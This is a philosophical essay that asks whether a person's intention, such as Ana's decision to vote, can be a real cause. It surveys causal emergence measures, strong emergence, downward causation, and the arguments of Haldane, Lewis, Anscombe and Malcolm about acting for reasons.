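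Hoel then moves from the finest description to coarser ones in steps, and credits each step with what it adds to the score. In one of his examples, eight states fall into two groups of four, and the total score is 0.41. The finest description contributes 0.14, the division into two groups contributes 0.18, and the steps between them contribute the rest. Jansma and Hoel extended the method to every possible way of grouping a system's states. A system with only eight states has 4,140 possible groupings. They credit a grouping only if it scores higher than every finer grouping that leads up to it, and most groupings get no credit.

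According to Hoel, the new measure can detect emergence without assuming equal choices. The eight-state example supports this. If the experimenter chooses state 8 one time in eight at both levels, the fine score is 0.18 and the coarse score is 0.54. But the table shows that both descriptions then carry the same 0.54 bits. The new score divides those bits by the most that a system with that many states could carry, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two. The coarse score is higher because the same number of bits is a larger share of the coarse description's capacity.

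Hoel can reply that he is measuring how reliable causal relationships are, not how much information they carry. State 3 leaves open which state comes next, whereas the group settles that the system will stay in the group. State 3 settles that too, but it isn't necessary for that outcome, because the system would also have stayed in the group if it had started in state 4. List and Menzies made the same point about Ana's exact brain state, and Hoel's measure shows how far it applies in a given system.

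*Consilience in Causation* (2025) gives Hoel some further support. It compares measures of causation from several fields, and every one of them sometimes gave a higher value at the coarse level. Their agreement is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the measures all combine sufficiency and necessity, as Hoel himself says, and so are likely to rise and fall together.

Causal emergence disappears if the fine level is deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state. The world may be like this at its most fundamental level. In a deterministic theory with time-reversible laws, different states never merge, so a complete description of a closed system would already have a perfect score. Hoel answers that such a description would have to cover the whole universe, and he thinks talk of causes is meaningless if nobody can intervene from outside. Ana's brain is not closed, since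 heat, blood flow and sounds from the room all affect it. A description that covers only her neurons has to treat these influences as noise. But then how much causation "emerges" in her depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system.

### Groups whose members differ

The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee accept the grouping in the eight-state example, because the seven states do the same thing. They object when Hoel's original measure favours grouping states that do different things, as it does in his own second version of the example. There, the first seven states lead to one another with unequal probabilities, yet grouping them still raises the score from 0.81 to 1 bit.

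Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, compare such groups to total cholesterol. If the two main kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. Hoel gets a definite answer by giving every state in a group equal weight, as if every rise in total cholesterol were half one kind and half the other. If one state in a group left a caged animal alive and another killed it, this averaging would imply that the group leaves the animal half dead.

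Ana's intention could be a group of this kind. Some of the firing patterns that make it up might be firm, and others so weak that a frown from the chair would make her lower her hand. Grouping them might raise the score while hiding the difference that decides whether she votes. Eberhardt and Lee recommend grouping states only when their effects are the same or nearly so. Like Yablo, they think the right amount of detail in a cause depends on the effect we want to explain.

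They also found a problem: the best grouping can depend on how far ahead we look. In one system of three states, Hoel's measure favours grouping two of the states if we look one step ahead, but keeping all three apart if we look two steps ahead. By that standard, whether Ana's intention counts as an emergent cause could depend on how often a physiologist takes a reading. In the revised theory, Hoel excludes groupings that don't preserve the behaviour of the fine states over time, which should help. Jansma and Hoel dropped this check because it made no significant difference to their results, but their systems had at most 40 states.

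In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst argues that Hoel has found a better way of describing existing causal powers, not a new power at the higher level, since anyone who changes Ana's intention also changes her neurons. He does not think this makes intentions unreal. He borrows Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", roughly a regularity that lets someone make predictions without listing every detail. Which patterns do this is a fact about the world, not a matter of taste. Dewhurst adds that causation may be nothing more than patterns of this kind, in which case Ana's intention is as much a cause as anything is.

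### "Only what exists can cause"

Giulio Tononi, Hoel's doctoral adviser, draws a much stronger conclusion from related ideas in his integrated information theory of consciousness. The theory starts from features that he takes every experience to have, such as being a single whole with definite borders, and requires whatever physically underlies consciousness to have matching causal features. Its central quantity, integrated information, is roughly how much of a system's causal influence on itself would be lost if we divided the system into separate parts. Where several candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest value counts as conscious. The units of that system need not be single neurons, since Hoel and others have shown that integrated information, like effective information, can be highest at a coarse level.

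Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, apply the theory to free will, and begin by asking what could be easier than raising one's hand. They describe four experiences that lead up to a willed action: imagining alternatives, seeing reasons for one of them, deciding, and controlling the movement. In Ana's case, their argument is roughly this:

1. Only conscious beings exist in their own right. Everything else exists only from the point of view of some conscious being.
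2. Only what exists in its own right can truly cause anything.
3. When Ana decides to vote, the conscious being is Ana as a whole, not her neurons or atoms.
4. So Ana causes her hand to go up, and her neurons and atoms do not.

This would give Ana everything she could want, but the first two premises are very hard to believe. A landslide presumably has no experiences, so on this view it does not truly block a river. Fodor and Baker's objection to the exclusion argument therefore applies here too. Tononi and his colleagues also still assume that a whole and its parts cannot both be the cause, and simply choose the whole. Hoel says the rule that only the highest-scoring candidate counts is perhaps the most controversial part of the theory.

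The argument also would not give Ana any influence that a physicist had overlooked. To work out what a whole can do, Tononi and his colleagues ideally start from a table of probabilities for how its smallest units change. Someone with that table who knew what was going on around Ana could already calculate how likely her arm was to rise. Tononi and his colleagues are making a claim about which thing deserves to be called the cause, and they base it more on their account of existence than on any measurement.

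### A score for Ana

Jansma and Hoel make a more modest claim, that people are free only if the psychological level contributes significantly, in its own right, to how the brain and body work. This is an attractive condition for agency because we could turn out not to meet it. If grouping Ana's brain states by what she intends predicted her movements no better than grouping them at random, we would have good reason to doubt that her intentions guide her.

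No one is close to running this test on a whole brain. Jansma and Hoel assume that they know the probability of every transition, and nobody knows these probabilities for a brain. Researchers have applied the earlier measure to brain scans, but a scan records only the states the brain passes through, and the measure requires putting the brain into every possible state. For Ana, most of those would be states no living brain is ever in.

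A high score would help Ana answer someone who thinks that talk of intentions is just a vague way of talking about neurons. In the eight-state example, "she intends to vote" leaves out a great deal of noise but nothing that bears on whether she will still intend to a moment later. A high score would not refute Kim, because Hoel agrees that the fine level fixes everything above it.

A high score is also not evidence that anyone is acting. The dread that makes Ana's hand shake could score as well as her intention to vote. A light switch that reliably controls a bulb has a perfect score for reliability. Nobody thinks a dial is an agent, but a dial with 256 settings, each of which gives a lamp a different brightness, has an effective information of 8 bits, eight times that of Ana's intention in the example.

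## Strong emergence and causation from whole to part

Hoel's measures compare different descriptions of the same events. Strong emergentists make the bolder claim that some wholes change which events occur. They hold that when matter is organised in certain ways, the whole gains a causal power that its physical basis lacks. If people have such powers, the exclusion argument against Ana fails, because it assumes the completeness of the physical, which would be false.

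### What a new power would be

Jessica Wilson's book *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021) separates this view from a milder one. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, starts from the idea that emergence combines dependence with autonomy. An emergent feature exists only because matter is arranged in a certain way at that time, so it requires no soul, but it is distinct from the arrangement and has its own causal profile. She uses "power" in an undemanding sense, for whatever a feature contributes to what its bearer can do. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so attracting pins is a power of its magnetism and not of its mass. Her two definitions are then:

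- A feature is weakly emergent if it has some but not all of the powers of its physical basis, and no others.
- A feature is strongly emergent if it has at least one power that its physical basis lacks.

If Ana's intention is weakly emergent, every effect of the intention is also an effect of her neural activity. Wilson and Shoemaker share this subset view. If the intention is strongly emergent, it has at least one effect, perhaps the firing of a cell in her motor cortex, that her neural activity had no power to produce.

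McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, points out that no feature can be both weakly and strongly emergent in relation to the same basis, because weak emergence requires all of the feature's powers to belong to the basis and strong emergence requires at least one that does not. He also argues that weak emergence does not guarantee physicalism. Suppose a certain pattern of neural firing always came with an intention to vote, and this were a basic law of nature that nothing in physics explained. The intention might have no new powers, yet it would still be a fundamental addition to the world. McLaughlin would therefore require the connecting law to hold because of physical laws and conditions. This matters more for physicalism than for agency, because an addition with no new powers would not help Ana to raise her hand.

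### From silver chloride to persons

C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of strong emergence in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Chemists then could not calculate a compound's behaviour from that of its elements. Broad thought that, as far as anyone knew, even complete knowledge of silver and chlorine, separately and in other compounds, would not let a chemist deduce the properties of silver chloride, so the compound would need an extra law of nature. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain how two hydrogen atoms bond, and physicists went on to larger molecules, including benzene, Crick's example. McLaughlin argued in 1992 that discoveries like these defeated Broad's school, but that its reasoning had been coherent.

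Another of Broad's examples has held up better. He said that even an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability, who could work out the structure of an ammonia molecule, could not predict what ammonia smells like. But this claim is about how an experience feels, not about decisions.

Roger Sperry, who later won a Nobel Prize for studying patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres, revived the idea in the 1960s. His favourite illustration was a wheel rolling downhill. The wheel carries its molecules along paths that depend on its overall shape, whatever they would have done on their own, and Sperry thought that a train of thought carries nerve impulses along in a similar way. It is unclear whether he meant that wholes have new powers. William Hasker, Paul Meehl and Wilfrid Sellars thought that a whole could influence its parts only by altering the laws that govern them. *On emergence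 from the perspective of physical science* (2017) nevertheless reads Sperry as holding that conscious states influence neurons without violating the laws that govern neurons. The wheel fits this reading, since its shape is just the arrangement of its molecules, and each molecule obeys ordinary mechanics.

Timothy O'Connor thinks that when a brain reaches a suitable level of organisation, it gives rise to a person with the power to bring about their own intentions. This power depends on the brain but is not made up of the powers of the brain's particles. O'Connor has suggested that particles may always have had a disposition to generate such a power, but that it takes effect only when they are arranged in certain rare ways. On his view, a physicist who knew everything about Ana's particles except this disposition would sometimes wrongly predict what her arm would do.

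### Does choosing feel like a new power?

Wilson thinks that most of the usual examples of emergence, such as complex systems and ordinary objects, are plausibly weak. Free choice is the exception. Her book's chapter *Free will* connects the two kinds of emergence with two traditions. Compatibilists, she argues, give free choices a subset of the powers of their physical basis, which makes the choices weakly emergent. Libertarians hold that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, and they credit free choices with a new power. Wilson argues that some choices are of the libertarian kind. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

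1. When we choose, it seems to us that our choice brings things about in a way quite unlike anything that natural laws govern, whether those laws are strict or probabilistic.
2. We are entitled to accept how things seem unless we have good reason not to.
3. We have no good reason not to in this case.
4. So we are entitled to believe that some of our choices have a power beyond the lawful powers of their physical basis.

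The second premise is reasonable, since we rely on something like it whenever we trust our eyes. The first is more doubtful. As the debate ends, Ana is aware of weighing the motion, of being undecided and then of deciding. She notices no law governing her decision, but that is different from noticing that there is none. When a forgotten name comes back to her, she is also unaware of the brain process that retrieved it, and she does not conclude that no lawful process did. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza similarly complained that people think themselves free because they are conscious of their actions and ignorant of the causes.

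Wilson could answer that Ana's experience is more than an absence of awareness, because it positively seems to her that she can vote or abstain. It does seem that way to her, but it would also seem that way if her choice were weakly emergent, since she would still vote if she decided to vote and abstain if she decided to abstain. Her experience is therefore not evidence for one view over the other. The third premise depends on how good the evidence is for the completeness of the physical, and particularly on whether that evidence extends to brains.

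### Stones, whirlpools and Kim's dilemma

If Ana had a new power over her arm, she would have to exercise it on her own neurons, because they move the arm. Strong emergence therefore involves a puzzling kind of downward causation, in which a whole acts on its own parts. Schmietendorf (2026), in *How causal is “circular causality”?*, distinguishes this from the ordinary kind. When a stone breaks a window, a large object disrupts the bonds between tiny molecules, but nobody finds this puzzling, because the molecules belong to the glass and not to the stone.

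In Sperry's example, circling water makes up a whirlpool, and the whirlpool is supposed to make the water circle. Kim's objection is a dilemma about when this influence happens.

A whole might affect its parts at the same moment that they make it up. A whirlpool, for example, exists at a given moment only because the water is circling. If the whirlpool is also responsible for the circling at that moment, then the circling is responsible for itself. Kim doubts that anything can affect what it already wholly depends on.

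Suppose instead that the whirlpool at one moment affects where a molecule goes at the next. This removes the circularity, but the pushes from neighbouring molecules are already sufficient for the molecule's path. Either the whirlpool adds nothing to those pushes, or it sends the molecule somewhere they would not have sent it, which violates the completeness of the physical.

Strong emergentists have to accept the last option, and O'Connor openly does. For everyone else the dilemma is less serious than it looks, because the claim that the whirlpool "adds nothing" depends on the exclusion principle. Someone who rejects that principle can say the whirlpool made a difference to the molecule's path through the pushes of neighbouring molecules. The philosopher Mark Bedau describes downward causation this way, as the combined effect of many small causes, which appears only later. Ana's decision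 to keep her hand down can in this sense affect her motor neurons a fraction of a second afterwards, without any neuron breaking a law.

Some scientists think that wholes influence their parts by constraining them. A thin layer of fluid heated from below stays still at first, but beyond a critical temperature difference it organises itself into rolling cells. Hermann Haken, who founded a theory of self-organisation called synergetics, showed that a few quantities can describe such patterns, and said that these quantities "enslave" the individual elements of the fluid. Schmietendorf, following Achim Stephan, distinguishes two things this might mean. The mathematics supports the first, that a few variables are enough to represent the whole pattern, but not the second, that the pattern causes the parts to move as they do.

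The philosopher and physicist Robert Bishop defends the causal reading. He thinks the laws for the elements leave several motions possible, and the rolling cells determine which one occurs. Schmietendorf objects that synergetics starts from equations that already fully specify how the elements move, so the rolling cells have nothing left to determine. She concludes that the present debate tends to favour reductionist interpretations, although it is not over. Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, include constraints and circular causality among the ordinary features of weak emergence. A body dies if some of its cells take too much from the others, as in cancer. This limits what the cells of a surviving body can be doing, and the limit requires no new force.

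### Eight criteria for an agent

Constraints also matter in an attempt by two neuroscientists to show that a whole organism can be a cause. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, list eight conditions, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Thermodynamic autonomy: a boundary, such as a cell membrane or skin, keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
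2. Persistence: the system lasts as an organised pattern while its atoms come and go.
3. Endogenous activity: the system is active without outside prompting. A mental task changes the activity of the relevant brain areas by only one or two percent of the background level.
4. Holistic integration: what each part does depends on what the others are doing.
5. Low-level indeterminacy: the exact physical state at one moment does not fix the next.
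6. Multiple realisability: the system responds to higher-level patterns, whichever physical states make them up.
7. Historicity: evolution and learning have shaped how the system responds.
8. Agent-level normativity: events are good or bad for the organism as a whole.

The fourth condition bears on the worry that some part of Ana, such as her motor cortex, raises her arm and she does not. This worry is different from Kim's. Potter and Mitchell describe how a bacterium swims towards food. Biologists have traced a pathway from a receptor in its membrane to the whip-like tail that moves it, but how the bacterium responds to the same chemical also depends on its metabolic state, the temperature and the acidity. The pathway seems to work alone only because experimenters hold everything else steady. In a brain, the activity that leads to a decision is spread more widely still. This is a good reason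 to reject the claim that one small region decides for Ana.

Only the fifth condition seems to require a gap in physics. Potter and Mitchell think low-level indeterminacy creates "causal slack" which an organism's higher-level organisation can take up. But suppose quantum theory gives the right probabilities for Ana's brain. The organisation of her neurons is part of the physical state that fixes those probabilities, so no slack remains for it to take up separately. If the organisation changed those probabilities, quantum theory would be false of brains. Potter and Mitchell don't claim this, and they say their account is compatible with physicalism.

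They could drop the fifth condition without losing much. A neuron that fires whenever enough signals arrive, whatever their exact timing, would do so in a deterministic world too. Their argument that the higher-level pattern is the cause is List and Menzies's difference-making argument, which does not require indeterminacy.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They say that neurons and molecules have no reasons for what the whole organism does, so a system driven entirely by its lowest-level constituents could not be an agent. This is close to inferring that Ana cannot decide because none of her atoms can.

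Potter and Mitchell also argue that an organism's present state does not fully explain what it does. Bacteria swim towards food because ancestors that did so left more descendants. This explains why a bacterium has the chemical pathway that produces this behaviour, which a chemist's account of the pathway does not. But the ancestors influence today's bacterium only through the structure it inherited. Someone who knew that structure in full could predict the bacterium's movements without knowing any history, so the history explains its powers but does not add to them.

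### Ellis, Rovelli and two planets of chess players

The cosmologist George Ellis makes stronger claims about physics. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis 2020) includes an exchange with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who accepts that we need higher-level concepts to understand the world but denies that this shows anything is missing from microphysics. Rovelli's example is a drop of water that comes slightly further up a beach in Marseille because of Jupiter. Nobody could calculate this by adding up the pull of every grain of matter in the solar system, so we talk about planets, but Jupiter's pull is just the combined pull of its grains.

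Rovelli also imagines two planets where people play chess by slightly different rules. The rules change what the players do, but they could not differ if the planets were physically the same, because the players have to remember them, and different memories require different connections between neurons. So although the rules look like something abstract moving matter, a difference in higher-level context always comes with a physical difference.

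Ellis grants that the underlying laws never change, but replies that they determine what a brain will do only over very short times. Over longer periods new information keeps arriving, and learning alters the connections through which ions and electrons flow. The state of Ana's brain at breakfast does not settle how she votes in the evening, because it does not include what the speakers will say. This is true, but so is the equivalent claim about a kettle, whose state at breakfast does not settle whether somebody will switch it on.

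The obvious response is to include the speakers, the room and as much of the universe as necessary. Ellis argues that this would still not fix a unique result, citing quantum chance, chaotic weather and the unpredictable mutation of microbes, among other reasons. But chaos is compatible with determinism. He also argues that what Ana hears cannot determine the exact state of her brain, because many exact states could store the same information. But Rovelli never said that the sounds alone do this. Together with the prior state of her brain and its surroundings, they may determine the next state, or at least its probability.

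That leaves quantum chance. Ellis complains that physics yields only statistics, whereas he wants to know why particular events happen, such as why certain words appear in Rovelli's emails. But if the higher level leaves the probabilities unchanged, appealing to it cannot explain why one possible outcome occurred and not another.

Rovelli asks Ellis whether higher levels select quantum outcomes over and above the probabilities. Ellis answers that wholes act by changing the constraints under which the laws operate, and that this requires no change to the physics. For instance, voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens a channel and lets ions through. But an open channel is also an arrangement of atoms, which Rovelli can include in his microphysical description. Here Ellis seems to be redescribing what physics already covers. Ellis (2023) comes close to saying so in *Efficient, Formal, Material,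 and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, where he defines causes as difference-makers and sets aside whether lower-level facts alone could predict higher-level behaviour. He still denies that any level of physics is causally complete by itself, but if causes are difference-makers, this need not conflict with the claim that physical states are sufficient for what follows.

### A network that corrects itself

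Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, engineers at the University of Tokyo, have tried to build a mechanism by which a whole acts on its parts. Their *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism* (2026) uses negative feedback, in which a system measures an error and then acts to reduce it, as a thermostat does. They propose that the brain measures the error at the level of wholes and corrects it at the level of parts.

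The wholes are modules of a neural network, each of which computes a mathematical function, and the parts are the connections inside the modules. The researchers choose an equation that the modules should satisfy, for example that applying module A and then module B gives the same result as applying B and then A. The network adjusts its connections until the equation holds. Because the equation is about the modules, no single connection can satisfy or violate it.

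Ohmura and Kuniyoshi tested the idea on an artificial network that learned to turn one picture of a coloured letter into another. The median error in the equation was about 0.0002 with the feedback on and 0.056, about three hundred times larger, with it off. The feedback worked as designed, but the researchers had written the equation into the training procedure, and a computer carried out each adjustment by ordinary arithmetic. They acknowledge that they have no evidence of such a mechanism in living brains.

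For a brain to act by itself in this way, something in it must choose the equation. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say this takes additional neural circuits outside the modules. Elsewhere they say that when one physical thing controls another, as the motor cortex controls a muscle, this does not count as causation from whole to part. By that standard, when a separate circuit changes the equation and the connections adjust, one part of the brain has acted on another.

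The same difficulty affects the formal version. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, first show how a higher-level feature can become unnecessary. Let x be the state of the parts and X a feature that depends entirely on it, so that X = b(x). Then b(x) can replace X in any law, and X is no longer needed. They call such a feature epiphenomenal. To avoid this result, they add a list of labels that specifies which modules to combine and in what order, and a separate law that governs how the list changes. They suggest that this law plays the role of "I". The labels cannot be replaced in the same way because they do not depend on x, so something other than the parts under control must store them.

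They also set the standard for escaping epiphenomenalism too high. The boiling in List and Menzies's flask depends entirely on the molecules, so a physicist could replace it in the equations with terms for the molecules, yet it makes a difference to whether the glass breaks. The substitution shows that a calculation can do without the higher-level term, which is weaker than showing that the feature has no effects.

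Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, do not claim that their mechanism requires a gap in physics. They distinguish a physical description, which records how states follow one another, from a causal description, which adds a direction. F = ma has no direction, but pushing a cart makes it accelerate, whereas its acceleration does not produce the push. They grant that if one ignores these directions, their model becomes an ordinary dynamical system with a single level, in which physical states alone determine what happens. The direction of causation is worth describing, but it does not give the whole a power that its parts lack.

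### Is there room for a new force?

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that strong emergence conflicts with what physicists know about ordinary matter. The electrons and atomic nuclei in a brain interact through forces that physicists have measured very precisely. If an unknown particle or force could noticeably push them, the same interaction would let physicists produce the particle by colliding ordinary ones, or detect the force in sensitive laboratory measurements. Physicists have looked and found nothing strong enough. Undiscovered particles may well exist, but they must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to move an ion in Ana's brain.

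Carroll adds that, in quantum field theory, an electron's behavior depends on the fields at its location. It makes no difference whether the electron is in a brain or a rock, except to the extent that the surrounding matter changes those fields. A strong emergentist must therefore say that the theory is wrong inside brains, and should specify which term in the equations changes.

O'Connor could reply that colliders test a few particles at a time, whereas the power he has in mind appears only in highly organised matter. That is a fair point, and it means Carroll's argument is still an extrapolation. But Carroll is extrapolating from a theory that has worked in all the conditions where anyone has tested it, including in large and complicated molecules. No strong emergentist has proposed a rival equation or pointed to a neuron that violates the existing one. Together, these points give us a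 good reason for doubt, contrary to Wilson's third premise.

In *The problem of what exists*, the physicist Paul Davies suggests another way to make room for strong emergence. Physicists assume that the microscopic laws fix the behaviour of a complex system in principle, even if nobody can do the calculation. Davies considers the view that a law does not legitimately apply where the calculation would exceed the computing capacity of the whole universe. Sufficiently complex systems might then have no complete microscopic account for strong emergence to contradict. But this requires the controversial idea that matter can follow a law only if something could compute the result. Even if that idea is correct, it shows only that microscopic laws leave something open, and it gives no reason to think that people's choices settle it.

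Carroll's argument does not count against the views of Potter and Mitchell, Ellis or the Tokyo researchers as long as they propose no new forces or altered probabilities. Carroll thinks it is correct to say that people make choices, because this is a useful way of talking about large collections of particles.

### Sapolsky and Mitchell on what neurons do

In *Determined* (2023), the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky draws on biology to argue that emergence cannot give us free will. He accepts that emergence happens. Ants that follow a few simple rules can together find an efficient route to food that no single ant has worked out. But each ant does not become cleverer by belonging to the colony. He thinks people who base free will on emergence imagine that the mind can release its neurons from the rules they otherwise follow.

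This is a fair criticism of strong emergentists. It does not affect those who hold that Ana's intention is weakly emergent, because they never said that her neurons follow special rules. An ant in a colony follows the same rules as an ant alone, but it walks somewhere else because other ants have laid a trail. Similarly, a neuron from Ana's motor cortex would obey the same electrochemistry in a laboratory dish, but it would not fire there when the chair called for votes. The organisation of the whole affects what each part does without changing what kind of thing the part is.

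Sapolsky also argues that nobody chose the genes, upbringing and circumstances that made them what they are. This argument concerns determinism and moral responsibility, and someone could accept it and still agree that Ana voted.

Kevin Mitchell, whose book *Free Agents* came out in the same month as *Determined*, replied to Sapolsky on his blog. He objects that the studies in *Determined* mostly show influences. A finding that hunger or stress shifts a group's average behaviour does not show that either one fixed what any one person did. He is right about the individual studies, but Sapolsky's claim is about all the influences combined, and no set of averages could establish or refute that. Mitchell also appeals to the indeterminacy of physics, which helps Ana no more than it did in his work with Potter. His better point is that organisms' structure lets them act on what matters to them,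 so explaining an action by its neural causes need not leave out the organism's reasons.

Sapolsky challenges his opponents to show him a neuron that helped produce some behaviour independently of everything in its biological past. Mitchell does not need to find one, because a neuron that fired independently of everything that had happened to Ana would also fire independently of the debate she had just heard, and the movement it caused would be more like a spasm than a vote.

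## Whether a physical being can act for reasons

Ana's neurons respond to the debate, but they receive only electrical and chemical signals, not arguments. If those signals determine what she believes and how she votes, it can seem that she doesn't believe or do anything for a reason. Some philosophers add that if atoms produced reductionists' belief in reductionism, reductionists don't hold that belief for a reason either and cannot rationally assert it.

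### Epicurus and the man who blames necessity

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (died 270 BC) believed that everything consists of atoms and empty space, but he made an early argument of this kind against other atomists. It appears in book 25 of his *On Nature*, which survives in three damaged papyrus copies from Herculaneum, buried by Vesuvius in AD 79. Sedley pieced the passage together in *Epicurus' Refutation of Determinism*.

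Epicurus argues against an opponent who says that everything happens by necessity. In defending this view, the opponent takes credit for reasoning well and blames Epicurus for talking nonsense, so he treats them both as responsible for what they think. He can answer that necessity made him argue this way, and repeat this whenever Epicurus raises the point again. Epicurus replies that the opponent still takes credit for his reasoning each time. If he goes on praising and blaming people as before, he has only renamed our agency "necessity".

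Sedley thinks Epicurus underestimates this opponent, who could consistently treat his own arguments as one more cause acting on his listeners. The opponent can also distinguish good reasoning from bad, just as a teacher can mark a sum wrong without deciding whether the pupil could have got it right.

Scholars disagree about what Epicurus thought a reasoning self was. Sedley thinks Epicurus was arguing against followers of Democritus who reduced everything to atoms. He translates one passage as saying that a person's developed character becomes distinct from the atoms "in a transcendent way". He concludes that for Epicurus the self emerges from atoms and can then move them in ways that physical law alone would not, which would make Epicurus a strong emergentist. Epicurus also held that atoms occasionally swerve at random, and Sedley thinks the swerve was meant to leave room for the self's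 influence.

O'Keefe (2005), in *Epicurus' reductionist response to Democritean fatalism*, argues that Epicurus remained a reductionist. On this reading, Epicurus objected to Democritus' denial that minds and reasoning are real, and to the fatalism that follows from it, and he tried to show that atomism doesn't require this denial. O'Keefe (2013), in *Epicurus' Garden*, adds that Epicurus thought the mind was a body because only a body can move a body, and took it to be an organ in the chest made of four kinds of particle.

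The evidence for an emergent self is weak. The word Sedley translates as "transcendent" literally means something like "separative", and the surviving fragments of the book never mention the swerve. Sedley's best evidence is a line saying that the nature of people's atoms contributes nothing to some of their behaviour. But "nature" here may mean only the constitution they were born with, which they can overcome by reasoning, as a natural coward can learn courage. The argument against the opponent works on either reading, since it requires only that people really do reason.

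### Sound chemically and sound logically

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a well-known modern version of the argument in *Possible Worlds* (1927). He wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true, since they might be sound chemically without being sound logically. He would therefore have no reason to believe that his brain consisted of atoms.

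Haldane (1940) nevertheless declared himself a materialist in *Why I am a Materialist*, though he added that he did not mean he was a machine. In 1954 he withdrew the argument in a short article, "I Repent an Error", because computing machines had persuaded him that a thing can obey the laws of physics and of logic at once.

A pocket calculator gives correct answers through purely physical causes. When someone enters 7 + 5, each switch inside changes only because of the voltages that reach it, and the display shows 12. Engineers arranged the switches to produce 12 from this input because 7 + 5 is 12. The answer therefore has both an electrical and an arithmetical explanation. A faulty calculator that shows 13 obeys the same physical laws, so those laws don't guarantee a correct answer, but they don't prevent one either.

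The calculator gets its logic from its engineers. Nobody engineered Ana, but natural selection and learning have arranged her neurons. When she added wrongly as a child, a teacher corrected her, and her brain changed. Alvin Plantinga objects that natural selection favours useful behaviour, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. This is a good reason to distrust hunches about matters that never affected our ancestors' survival, but a weaker reason to distrust beliefs that people have tested with instruments and against one another's objections, such as the belief in atoms.

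C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, argued in *Miracles* (1947) that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. He compared two men who think a black dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled, while the other has been terrified of black dogs since one bit him in childhood. Once we learn where the second man's belief came from, we stop treating it as evidence about the dog. Lewis thought that naturalists, who hold that nature is all there is, must treat every belief this way.

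Elizabeth Anscombe replied to C. S. Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. She pointed out that a childhood fright is an irrational cause, whereas a nerve impulse is merely non-rational. We distrust beliefs that come from frights because we have found that frights often mislead people, and nobody has found this of nerve impulses in general. She also distinguished the "because" that gives a cause, as in "He thinks so because of certain events in his brain", from the "because" that gives a ground, as in "It is so because the dog is always muzzled". We judge a ground by asking whether it supports the conclusion, so a belief can have both a cause and a ground.

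Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. He accepted the distinction between a belief's grounds and its causes, but asked what a ground has to do with anyone's coming to believe something. If the causes would have produced the belief whether or not there was a good ground for it, the ground seems to play no part in explaining the belief. Anscombe thought the new version was much better, and it does raise a harder question. When a person believes something for a reason, that reason must help explain why she believes it, and it is not enough that a good reason exists.

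### Malcolm's paradox

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm pressed a similar question about action. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, uses "mechanism" for the view that a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict every bodily movement that no outside force causes, without mentioning desires or intentions. His example is a man who climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof. The argument, slightly condensed, is this:

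1. If mechanism is true, states of the man's nervous system are sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly this way even if he had not intended to fetch his hat or to climb.
3. An intention causes a movement only if the movement would not have occurred without it. So, if mechanism is true, intentions never cause movements.
4. Part of what it means to intend something is that one does it unless something interferes. Creatures whose intentions never affected their behaviour would therefore have no intentions.
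5. So if mechanism is true, nobody does anything intentionally.
6. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally.
7. So if anyone asserts that mechanism is true, it is false.

Malcolm derives a second paradox from step 5. Saying something for a reason also requires an intention, so nobody could have rational grounds for asserting mechanism.

Malcolm compares the first paradox to a man saying "I am unconscious". The man's statement cannot be true while he is asserting it, though other people can say it of him. But nobody can consistently assert mechanism. Malcolm does not conclude that mechanism is false, because it might have been true of a world without speakers, and because he is reluctant to tell scientists what they cannot discover.

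The paradox adds less to the argument than it seems to. If the first five steps were sound, Ana's vote would refute mechanism just as any philosopher's assertion would, because she raised her hand intentionally. The argument therefore depends on whether neural explanations leave no room for intentions, which depends on step 2.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. From step 1 we know what happens if the man's nervous system is in a certain state, but not what would have happened if he had lacked the intention. To reach step 2, Malcolm must assume that the man's nervous system could have been in the same state without the intention. Alvin Goldman attacked this inference in 1969, denying that sufficient neural states make desires and intentions unnecessary. If the neural activity realizes the intention, the man could have lacked the intention only if the activity had been different, in which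 case he might have stayed on the ground.

Malcolm anticipated a reply like this from an identity theorist. He answered that it is meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain. But scientists identified temperature with molecular motion without first having to locate temperature. Malcolm also objected that epiphenomenalism would allow a neural state that always caused climbing to cause an intention *not* to climb. This is a good objection, but it helps the identity theorist. If, as step 4 implies, nothing counts as an intention to climb unless it tends to produce climbing, a state that regularly makes the man climb cannot be an intention not to.

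In another of Malcolm's examples, a man turns a doorknob just as a hidden motor opens the door. The man does not open the door, because the motor would have opened it anyway. Malcolm then imagines another motor turning the knob, and finally a complete neural explanation of the hand's movement. The last case differs from the others because the neural activity, unlike the motors, is not independent of what the man does or intends.

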